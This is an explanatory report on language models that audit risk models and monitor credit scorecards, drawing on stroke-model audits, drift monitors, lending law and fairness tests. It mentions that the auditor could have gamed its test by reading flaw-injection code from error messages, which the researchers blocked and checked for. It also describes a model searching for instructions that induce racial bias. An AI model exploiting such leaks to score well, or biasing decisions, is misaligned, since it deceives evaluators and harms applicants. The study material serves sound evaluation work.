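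The eight clean models ranked patients about equally well, and none did better than the logistic regressions. This fits Rudin's claim that simple methods often match complex ones on structured data. Only the logistic regressions and additive models are transparent enough to count fully as trusted models, so the results for each kind of model should be considered separately.

Each flaw changed the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. One flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds of death for patients aged 65 or over who had both trouble with language and a loss of half their visual field. If the original model gives such a patient a 40% risk of dying, the odds are 2 to 3, or 0.67, and the log-odds are −0.41. The flaw lowers the log-odds to −1.41, which corresponds to odds of 0.245 and a risk of 20%. The flawed copy underestimates the risk for 7% of patients and leaves the other predictions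 unchanged.

Other copies had a reversed risk factor. In one, drowsiness on joining the trial lowered the predicted risk by as much as it had raised it in the original. The remaining copies had an implausible step, such as a sudden drop of 1 in the log-odds above age 78.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could not see a model's formula or any patient records. Its only tool ran code that could request predictions for invented patients. For example, it could change one patient's age from 77 to 79 and compare the results. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the tool. Its instructions were to report problems that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected, and they did not mention planted flaws.

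Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages could reveal the code that added the flaw, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored highly just by reading them. They removed this information and later checked every use of the tool for attempts to look inside it. They found none in these runs.

### What the audit found

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

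The missed flaw was in a logistic regression and reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). For a patient with a 20% risk without the disorder, the original model would predict about 25% with it, and the flawed copy about 16%. This was the smallest of the reversals. Most of the planted flaws were much larger, so the study provides little evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra would find subtle ones.

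Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24. It searched combinations of up to three conditions for groups with unexpectedly high or low predictions, checked a list of known risk factors for reversed effects, and looked for large jumps in age, blood pressure and time since the stroke. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and supplied the list of risk factors. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to improve it. A hospital worried only about these three kinds of flaw would still do better with the script, which is easy to rerun and inspect.

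GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to approximate each model's predictions. Its formulas matched the predictions more closely than the additive formulas Liu and Yang fitted for comparison, but they were longer, with a median of 128 terms rather than 42. They could be useful for further testing, but few clinicians would work through one.

### Long lists of problems

GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Liu and Yang had written a program in advance to check each report against the model, and expected at most 10% to fail. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. They then sorted the failures by what the audited model actually did:

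| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports that failed because the effect was too small described steps in boosted trees or additive models, whose predictions are built from steps. The median effect was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% risk to 22.5%. GPT-6 Astra had described these models correctly, but the prompt had asked only for problems worth correcting, and few reviewers would want such a small step corrected.

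Its claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were much less reliable. The program could check 113 of these claims, and 22 passed. At least 21 of those described planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 claims passed. However, 29 of the claims that failed were true for some patients.

Clean models drew more reports than flawed ones, 17.3 per run against 10.0, so a hospital can't use the number of reported problems to judge a model's condition. A possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra concentrated on a large flaw when there was one and otherwise filled the list with small irregularities. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models it reported at least one problem. The first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 of the 24 runs, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. ("Clean" means only that Liu and Yang planted nothing, so some of the reports that passed may describe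 real faults.)

The kind of model mattered even more. Logistic regressions drew 1.5 reports per run, neural networks 4.1, boosted trees 19.0 and additive models 22.5. The logistic regressions drew about 36 reports over 24 runs, and at least 15 of those were of planted flaws, which is encouraging for institutions that use simple formulas. Smooth predictions seem to matter more than transparency, though, because additive models are also transparent and drew the most reports. Many scorecards award points by age band or income band, which creates steps in their predictions, so auditing one might also produce a long list.

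### False alarms about whole models

These rates roughly indicate how often an alarm about a whole model would be correct. Suppose a group of hospitals audits 100 models, and 5 of them have a flaw as large as the planted ones. If the group investigates every model with at least one reported problem, it will investigate the 5 flawed models and about 83 of the 95 sound ones, so only about 6% of its alarms will be correct.

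Suppose instead that it investigates a model only when the first problem on that model's list passes the program's check. It would then investigate about 24 sound models and nearly all the flawed ones, about 29 in total, so about one alarm in six would be correct. That share is still low, but 29 investigations are manageable, whereas the invented bank's formula raised more than 20,000 alarms. The estimate of 24 is based on only eight clean models, so it could be far off.

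Multiple testing explains why long lists contain so many false alarms. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, point out that each group of patients an auditor examines is a separate test. If an auditor examines 1,000 groups for which the model works normally, a test that wrongly flags 5% of them will produce about 50 false alarms. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. Rauba and colleagues therefore have a language model use its background knowledge to propose a short list of groups where the model being tested is likely to fail, and then test only those.

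### Checking each report by program

Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report before a person reads it. A program can do this because GPT-6 Astra gave its reports in a fixed form. To check a reported step at age 70, the program sets every patient's age to just below 70, then to just above it, and compares the risk model's average predictions. To check a reported subgroup, it fits a formula in which each input has a separate effect, then measures how far the risk model's predictions for the group differ from the formula's.

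These checks need no outcome data and would remove the 15% of reports that describe something that isn't in the model. The hospital can also choose how large a change must be to be reported. Liu and Yang's program required a change of 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% risk to about 24%. Their script required 0.5 for steps and subgroups and still found all 16 planted flaws of those kinds, so a higher threshold could remove many trivial reports without missing flaws of that size.

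A report that passes may still describe something harmless, because the program tests only whether the model behaves as reported. If patients' real risk also jumps at 70, the model's step there is correct. Checking this requires outcome data, which Rauba and colleagues use in their tests. In one example, their language model proposed that a health model would be less accurate for older patients and for patients with several other illnesses. The data supported the first idea: accuracy was 19 percentage points lower for patients aged 72 and over. The difference for patients with several other illnesses was under 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

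A second part of the stroke study shows why the data are needed. GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that it considered unexpected, such as two inputs that together raised the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested 601 of these on patients who joined the trial later, and 11% held, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical search of the training data produced a shorter list of 101 of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held.

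When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that the training data also supported, the two methods did about equally well (33% and 30%), and most of GPT-6 Astra's successes were also on the other list. Its background knowledge seems to have added little. Some of the relationships that failed may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. Still, most of what looked surprising in these models was probably noise learned in training.

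### Flaws that nobody has announced

The main gap in the stroke study is that the prompt defined a problem as one of the three kinds of flaw Liu and Yang had planted: an effect in the wrong direction, a group with unexpectedly high or low predictions, or an abrupt step. They acknowledge that a general auditor would have to be shown to work on other kinds of flaw. In the pneumonia data, for example, missing albumin values appeared as zeros, which a model can treat as extremely low readings.

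Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) partly tested this kind of search in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They trained small neural networks to apply four written rules that decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the networks' internal numbers, but no tools and no hint about the kind of flaw. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. The task was easier than auditing a risk score in one respect, because the rules specified exactly what each network should do. Ordinary code that compared the networks' decisions with the rules detected every flaw in under a second.

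Claude Opus 5.5 did worse when a network showed little or no sign of a flaw. It found only one of three hidden triggers, which made a network mishandle some requests when the volume to be irradiated fell within a narrow range. Of five healthy networks, it cleared only two without being forced to answer. It raised a false alarm about another, and its proposed repair changed two numbers and turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. An auditor that can only report problems could not have caused these errors, so a hospital that lets the auditor propose repairs should test each one before using it.

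Some flaws come from the training records. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and omitted many deaths of women farmers over 65 from the records, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. A network trained on these records underestimated the women's risk. With a tool for calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs, and it raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on complete records. It did as well with queries alone as with access to the network's internal numbers, so a hospital could audit a supplier's model without obtaining its files.

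Here too, the prompt asked specifically for groups with unexpected predictions. But the experiment shows an advantage of querying the risk model over checking its predictions against outcomes. The deaths missing from the training data were also missing from the outcome records, so testing against them would not have revealed the flaw.

### Outcomes that past decisions shaped

Accurate records can also produce a misleading model. Suppose a certain type of family has a 40% chance of being reported again to a child-welfare hotline if nobody investigates, and a 10% chance if the family is investigated and supported. If the hotline has investigated 80% of these families, 16% of them will have been reported again. A model trained on all the records will predict 16%, and staff may decide that such a family can be left alone, although its risk without help is 40%. One solution is to train the model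 only on families that nobody investigated, provided they were otherwise similar to the rest.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models notice this problem. They asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and job training, and checked whether the code estimated what would happen without intervention. Without a hint, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code that did so in 23% of responses for child welfare, 2% for healthcare and 78% for job training. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on job training because researchers have often used the job-training data to study this problem.

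The newest models' success rose to at least 99% in all three settings when they were given a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. The models could evidently solve the problem but often did not do so without that description. The same could be true of flaws that the stroke study's prompt did not name.

An auditor only has to mention the problem, not write code that solves it. The newest models did better by that standard. Without a hint, they mentioned the problem in 80% of responses for child welfare, 81% for job training and 42% for healthcare, but they often went on to write code that ignored it. Auditing an existing model is a different task and may be harder. An auditor that can only query predictions would see the 16% but not the investigations that produced it, so the institution would have to explain how it collected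 the data.

Human reviewers may not catch what the auditor misses. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised experiment in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's arbitrarily assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome to measure. An institution can list known traps in the auditor's instructions, but that helps only with problems its staff have already thought of.

### Watching for drift

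An audit also can't reveal drift that comes later, when patients, equipment or treatment change. Conventional drift monitors measure how much recent data differ from data from a reference period. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a typical design, in which each hospital that uses a model has its own monitor.

 

Each monitor calculates a drift score, usually a p-value, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Combining the results from all the hospitals shows how widespread the change is.

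Another common score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each category, it multiplies the recent share by the logarithm of the recent share divided by the old share, and adds up the results. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients used to be over 75 and 30% are now. The score is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about 0.03. If the share rises to 40%, the score is about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor would report drift only once the share of older patients had about doubled. The score does not show why the share changed or whether the model's predictions became less accurate. A model that handles age correctly may be just as accurate for older patients.

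The agent in *Feature Engineering for Agents* tries to interpret such scores. Conventional software first calculates each input's drift and its contribution to the predictions, and a language model then writes a report. In one example, a loan model's drift score for age was 0.0388, below the threshold of 0.1, but age had fallen from the third most important input to the fifth. The agent reported no significant drift but recommended watching the age distribution and investigating why age now mattered less.

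In tests on three synthetic datasets, GPT-4o used the agent's reports to answer multiple-choice questions about the monitoring results. GPT-4o also generated the data and wrote the questions. When Llama 3 70B wrote the reports, 92.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 59.0% for the next best way of prompting the same model. The test measures how much of the monitoring output the reports conveyed, not whether the agent detected drift sooner or recommended the right action.

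Much of the improvement also depended on ordinary code. The agent's first step arranges the monitoring results by input without using a language model. When the researchers removed that step in a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 88% to 21%.

A capable model could contribute more by estimating the trusted model's errors before the true outcomes are available. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a deployed model's error rate by combining a limited number of human labels with labels from a stronger model. In a test on question answering, this method raised the alarm sooner after the questions became harder, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) proposes having several language models judge a clinical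 triage tool's past results by majority vote, because manual review takes too much expert time.

Both methods suit questions that already have an answer. Nobody yet knows whether a patient will have a stroke in the next six months, so a language model's label would be another forecast, and if the two forecasts disagreed, either model could be wrong. Researchers could test a drift agent more fairly by planting changes in the data. They could change a laboratory's units in one stream of records and harmlessly raise the average age in another, then count how often the agent called for action in each.

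## Monitoring credit scorecards

Lenders may also wait years to learn whether a borrower repays or defaults, and they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. Many lenders use a scorecard and approve applicants whose points reach a cutoff.

### How a scorecard decides

Suppose a lender uses this scorecard and approves anyone who scores at least 150:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
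|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30%: 55; 30–70%: 40; over 70%: 15 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 75; one: 40; two or more: 10 |
| Time in current job | Over five years: 45; one to five years: 30; under one year: 15 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 20%: 50; 20–40%: 30; over 40%: 10 |

One applicant uses half of their credit limit, missed one payment last year, reports starting a job eight months ago and spends a quarter of their income on debt. The total is 40 + 40 + 15 + 30 = 125, so the scorecard declines the application.

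The points usually come from a logistic regression for the log-odds of default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βmxm

Here p is the chance of default, each x is a fact and each β is its weight. Lenders rescale the result so that more points mean less risk. If every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and a score of 150 means odds of 10 to 1 (a 9% chance of default), then a score of 125 means odds of about 4.2 to 1 (a 19% chance of default).

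A lender can override a scorecard by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override) or declining one who scored above it (a high-side override). If a monitor makes these changes, a low-side override vetoes the scorecard's rejection, and a high-side override adds an alarm that the scorecard did not raise.

### What an override has to achieve

Lenders can track how loans perform when loan officers override the scorecard, but they seldom publish the results, so there is little public evidence on how well officers choose their exceptions. The bail judges' record is a reason not to assume that loan officers choose well.

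Data on ordinary loans at least show how well a loan officer or a monitor would have to choose which decisions to override. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a model that predicts default on 56,311 loans issued in 2018 by the online lender Lending Club. The model uses boosted trees but applies a cutoff as a scorecard does. It would have declined 22,091 of the loans, of which 26% defaulted, and approved 34,220, of which 9% defaulted. Lending Club had made all these loans, so the outcomes are known on both sides of the cutoff.

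Borrowers repaid nearly three quarters of the loans that the model would have declined. An officer who approved such applicants at random would usually be repaid but could still lose money. Suppose the lender earns $15 on each $100 loan that is repaid and loses $50 on each one that defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of 15 / (15 + 50), or 23%, which is where Tiwari set the cutoff. At the declined loans' default rate of 26%, it loses about $2 per loan.

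The lender should therefore compare the default rate on its low-side overrides with the 23% break-even rate, not with the 9% rate on ordinary approvals. Overrides with a 15% default rate would default more often than ordinary approvals but would still earn about $5 each.

A high-side override pays only if the applicant's chance of default is above 23%, and the average approved applicant starts at 9%. The evidence against that applicant has to be about three times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay. For a low-side override, the evidence needed depends on the score. Tiwari works through one applicant with a 61% chance of default. Approving that loan would take evidence more than five times as common among people who repay. (Lending Club had already screened these borrowers, and the data leave out loans that were still running, so a bank's own figures would differ.)

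A low-side override approves an applicant the scorecard would reject, and the lender can eventually see from the loan's repayment whether the approval was a mistake. A high-side override rejects an applicant the scorecard would approve, so there is no loan to observe. To check these rejections, the lender would need shadow running, which means making the loans despite the monitor's objections. About 100 such loans would be enough to tell a default rate of 23% from one of 9%, though the results might take years.

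The Federal Reserve guidance supports this kind of check. It says that when a model's design relies substantially on expert judgement, comparing its results with real outcomes helps evaluate that judgement.

### Work for a language model

A language model reviewing the declined application might find from the pay slips that the applicant has held the same job for nine years and typed the wrong start date. Correcting the date would raise the total from 125 to 155, and the scorecard would then approve the loan. The model might also find a hospital letter that explains the missed payment, an explanation the scorecard has no input for. The lender could have the model review only applications with scores near the cutoff, say from 120 to 180, or check that the reasons in a refusal letter match the points the applicant lost.

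Correcting the date is the safest of these because it changes an input and leaves the decision to the scorecard. Anyone can confirm the date on the pay slip, and the new points fully explain the new result. The hospital letter is harder to use because someone has to judge how much it matters.

These uses are almost entirely proposals. No lender appears to have published default rates from a trial in which a language model monitored its scorecard, though some banks may be running such trials privately. In June 2026, US regulators were still questioning banks about their use of AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The OCC forecasts only that banks "may consider expanding" generative AI to material financial decisions, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

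Tiwari's system, CredWise, is one of the closest published designs, and it leaves the decision to a person. It gives a reviewer the predicted chance of default, the facts that raised or lowered it, relevant passages from the lending policy, and figures from the loan database. A separate component supplies each of these, and none can change the prediction. In tests, the system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component, and its best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. But Tiwari checked the complete package on only one applicant and did not study whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

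The same data show how a drift monitor could raise a misleading alarm about a credit model. Credit analysts often measure drift with the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of borrowers in each category. For the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using, the index rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, a large shift. But the model ranked borrowers about equally well in both years.

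### Reasons for a refusal

Compared with the best possible answers, the declined applicant lost 35 points for the missed payment, 30 for the new job, 20 for debt payments and 15 for credit use. Ordinary code can calculate and rank these losses, and a letter can list the largest ones.

US lenders need such reasons by law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The regulation's official commentary also covers lenders that combine a scorecard with another method:

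- If the applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from the scorecard.
- If the applicant passes the scorecard but a later judgemental assessment leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from that assessment.
- If the score falls in a grey band and a further assessment leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both.

Regulation B treats any method of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgemental, so a language model's assessment would probably fall into that category. A lender that let the model decline applicants who scored above the cutoff would then have to explain the model's judgement.

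The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once gave more specific guidance. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a 2022 circular addressed lenders' duty to give notices when they use complex algorithms, including AI. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender could not pick a reason from the sample form's checklist if it did not match the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, which impose the duty. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

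A language model is a poor source of these reasons. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 Lending Club loans. When given the correct ranking of reasons, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 attempts, which was a reference to missed payments in the past two months instead of two years.

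The language models did much worse when they had to find the reasons themselves. They received the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the outcome, and had to name the four most important of 24 facts. For a logistic regression, between 6% and 20% of their choices were correct. Random choices would get 17% right, and two of the three language models did worse than that. Adding two worked examples raised the best result to 52%. For boosted trees, the results were 10–23% without examples and at most 38% with them.

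The test was hard because the language models never saw the formula's weights. The answer key may also have lowered their scores. It multiplied each weight by the applicant's value without comparing the result with a typical applicant's, so a fact that affects everyone about equally could rank high. But a language model could still write a plausible refusal letter that gives the wrong reasons, so a lender should have code calculate the reasons and use the language model only to word or check the letter.

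### Whether overrides undo transparency

Giving a monitor the power to override a scorecard may defeat the purpose of keeping one. The argument runs:

1. Lenders keep a scorecard so that anyone can recompute a decision from its points.
2. If the monitor changes a share q of the decisions, the points give the wrong answer for that share.
3. The explanation for those decisions then has to come from the monitor, whose stated reasons may not be its real ones.
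4. So the lender loses transparency in exactly the cases where the monitor matters.

Suppose a scorecard declines 4,000 of 10,000 applicants. The monitor approves 100 of those 4,000 and declines 200 applicants whom the scorecard had passed. Then q is only 3%, but 200 of the 4,100 refusals, or nearly 5%, have no explanation in the scorecard, because those applicants had enough points for a loan.

The share q may also understate the loss. If the monitor reads every file, even an ordinary approval depends on the monitor not objecting, and nobody can recompute that part of the decision. This matters less to an applicant whom the scorecard declined and the monitor did not overrule, because the points still show why the score was too low. But they don't show why the monitor approved someone else with the same score. Restricting the monitor to the uncertain band would at least keep the scorecard's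 explanation complete for everyone outside that band.

High-side overrides, in which the monitor turns down an applicant whom the scorecard would approve, are the greater problem because the applicant must be able to learn the reasons for the refusal. No refusal notice is needed when the monitor approves someone whom the scorecard would reject. In fraud screening, vetoes carried the greater risk because they let frauds through.

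The argument is sound when the monitor gives a verdict, but it does not apply when the monitor finds an error that the lender can correct in the scorecard's inputs. Once the start date is corrected, the decision and its explanation still come from the scorecard. A lender can sometimes add new kinds of evidence to the scorecard too. If many files contain hospital letters and borrowers with such letters usually repay, the lender can add a line for the letters and validate it, but a broken-leg case is too rare for this.

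### Leaving the reasons to a person

For such rare cases, a lender could allow the monitor only to pass the file to a loan officer, who would decide and write down the reasons. The applicant would then get an explanation from someone who can answer questions about it.

This works only if the officer reaches an independent judgement. Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* cites psychological research in which people who watched for rare failures became desensitised and came to rely on automated answers. In the experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, analysts followed an AI agent's arbitrary preferences in 86% of choices. If loan officers did the same with 300 escalated files, the monitor would in effect decide 258 of them, even if the officers' written reasons were sincere.

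A high rate of agreement would not prove that officers were deferring to the monitor, because the monitor might be right. To find out, the lender could take the files that the monitor recommends declining and show officers the recommendation for only a random half. If officers decline 50% of the files with the recommendation and 45% without it, they are mostly making up their own minds. If the figures are 90% and 45%, the recommendation determines many of the refusals, and escalation has not solved the transparency problem.

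As a remedy, Breeden proposes giving a language model a list of statements that should be true of each case and having it check them one by one. The idea was developed for messages to customers, but it could suit loan files too. One statement might be that the start date on the form matches the one on the pay slip. An officer can check that in a minute, and the referral contains no recommendation to follow. The method can't cover a rare fact that nobody thought to put on the list, so the lender would still need to measure how officers respond to open-ended referrals.

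### Equal treatment

A monitor also has to treat similar applicants alike. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) describes a test using 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. It approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 of these and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 10. Allowing for chance, the true gap in approval rates is probably below one percentage point.

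The researchers then found that the numbers the model computes internally differed between the two groups of names. When they amplified that difference and added it to the numbers for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Similar changes rarely turned a refusal into an approval. In another model, Qwen2.5, the method worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, so the internal difference doesn't simply represent one group as riskier.

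A lender would write a model's instructions, though it would not normally alter the model's internal numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would create a racial gap without mentioning race. Under the most effective instructions, Gemma approved 38% of applicants with White-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names. Those instructions told the model to consider names, which a lender could forbid. Another set asked for a "professional" profile without mentioning names, and the approval rates were 16% and 8%, respectively. The set closest to what a lender might write for a monitor asked for closer scrutiny of files that seemed atypical, and produced a gap of about two percentage points.

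A fair result under one set of instructions therefore does not guarantee a fair result under another. A lender should repeat the matched-pair test with its own instructions and real documents whenever it changes either. Removing names would help, but pay slips and letters contain many other clues.

Approval rates may also miss unfairness in which applicants the monitor refers for further checks. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, ran simulated hiring committees made up of language models on altered versions of the same CVs. Final hiring rates were often fairly balanced, but signs of a candidate's identity affected how often the models requested further investigation, and career gaps prompted sceptical questions. Nobody carried out the investigations, so the study recorded only the requests. In lending, such a request could mean a week's delay and more paperwork for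 an applicant who eventually gets the loan. A lender should therefore compare both referral and approval rates across groups.

US law on these gaps changed in 2026. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effect on a group, even if the lender did not intend it. The CFPB removed that test effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on unintended effects did not change, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity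 Act itself still prohibits treating two identical applicants differently because of race.

### What supervisors look for

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. When the OCC issued its version, it also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Under the new guidance, banks should consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, and this advice applies well to a monitored scorecard. If a credit report wrongly lists a missed payment, and both the scorecard and the monitor use that report, their agreement is no evidence that the payment was missed.

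That guidance leaves out generative AI, for which the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in November. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what the OCC previously called AI. It lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review, but it creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests that a system's risk may depend on its potential consequences and on how much authority a bank gives it, rather than on its technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents, and a monitor that attaches notes to loan files would need lighter controls than one that can decline applicants.

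Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves an output before the bank acts on it, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person watches the system and can step in. Only the first fits the escalation design, in which an officer decides each referred case. The framework also says that AI does not change a bank's legal duties, though its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

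*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that about 79% of US banks also answer to state agencies, and that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Unlike the US guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. These systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. Applicants seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The credit category excludes systems that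 detect financial fraud, so a bank could face different duties for the same language model depending on whether the model reviews loan applications or checks card payments for fraud.

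## When the monitor's judgement can be trusted

A bank can log every verdict a monitor gives and assign staff to oversee it, as the AI Act will require for credit decisions, without knowing whether the verdicts are sound. The published evidence is mixed. The table compares eight cases, none of them from credit, where no lender appears to have published a trial.

| Case | Extra input for the monitor | Its power | Baseline | Result |
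|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarms at UCSD | Doctors' notes | Veto and added alarm, in the uncertain band | Risk score alone | Share of correct alarms up from 25% to 58%, same sensitivity |
| Synthetic laundering alerts | Customer records, bank policy, similar cases | Decides which alerts to escalate | Boosted trees | Better on precision and sensitivity; worse on both without the extra input |
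| Coinbase payments | The customer's recent payments, one by one | Added alarm | Boosted trees with summaries of past payments | Sensitivity 5 points higher; 22 points lower without the extra input |
| Parole hearings | Hearing transcript | None | Model with 91 variables | GPT-5 predicted rearrest better |
| PaySim fraud | Links between accounts, similar cases | Veto, added alarm, escalation | Classifier alone, 43 of 60 right | 39 of 60 right, 6 of 8 vetoes wrong |
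| Network security alarms | Surrounding logs | Veto | No veto | Five common designs each dismissed at least 40% of attack alarms |
| Sanctions names | None | Veto and added alarm | Best fuzzy matching | 92% fewer false positives, 11% more true matches |
| Stroke models with planted flaws | None | Reports only | Purpose-written script, 24 of 24 flaws | 23 of 24 flaws, but 60% of checkable reports failed |

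### New evidence or a second opinion

The table suggests that a monitor helps when it has information the trusted model lacks, and does harm when it only weighs the same evidence again. The best support comes from two studies that varied the input, the laundering study by Torres and colleagues and the Coinbase study. In both, the language model performed worse than the boosted trees until it was given the extra input, and then performed better.

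Sanctions screening doesn't fit this rule well. Allen and Hatfield gave the language models the same two strings as the fuzzy matcher, and the models still did far better. They attribute this to the models' knowledge of how companies abbreviate their names and, apparently, of the basic street layout of many large cities. The rule still holds if this knowledge counts as new information, but it is then weaker, because every language model has knowledge that a scorecard lacks. General knowledge can also mislead, as it did when gpt-4o-mini emphasized prior history when predicting reoffending.

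Sharma's fraud agent is an exception in the other direction, because it had more evidence than the classifier and did worse. It was instructed to treat the classifier's score as the strongest single signal, but it still overruled the score based on distances to past cases. This may be partly because the extra evidence was not very useful. When Sharma gave the classifier itself the data on links between accounts, its average precision on the full test set fell slightly, from 0.768 to 0.761.

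Even the sepsis case supports the rule only in part. Mixtral did badly when Shashikumar and colleagues asked it for a verdict on the same notes that proved so useful in the full system. So a monitor seems to need evidence that bears on the trusted model's mistakes, in a design that stops weak evidence from overruling strong evidence. (The stroke audit is a separate matter, because GPT-6 Astra was looking for faults in a model and not judging patients.)

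Eight such different cases can't establish this, but an institution can test it by running the monitor twice on its own cases, once with the whole file and once with only the trusted model's inputs. If the monitor overrides the trusted model about as often and on the same cases in both runs, it is mostly reweighing evidence the trusted model already had.

### Errors that coincide

New evidence matters because it gives the monitor a chance to be right where the trusted model is wrong. Suppose the invented bank's formula misses 200 of 1,000 frauds, and a monitor that can add alarms also misses 200 of the 1,000 when the bank tests it alone. A fraud gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses 20% of the 200 frauds the formula missed, or 40, and catches the other 160.

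*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures the dependence between two judges as the rate at which both give a particular answer, minus the product of their separate rates. If both models miss 120 frauds, their joint miss rate is 12% and the product of their separate miss rates is 4%, a difference of 8 percentage points. That is half the largest possible difference here, so the correlation is 0.5. The table below assumes that the monitor also adds 10,000 false alarms and that each review costs $20.

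| Correlation of errors | Frauds both miss | Extra frauds caught | Review cost per extra fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | $1,270 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | $2,520 |
| 0.9 | 184 | 16 | $12,520 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | No fraud found |

The monitor flags 80% of all frauds in every row. If the bank tested it alone, the monitor would get the same score whether it caught most of the frauds the formula missed or none of them.

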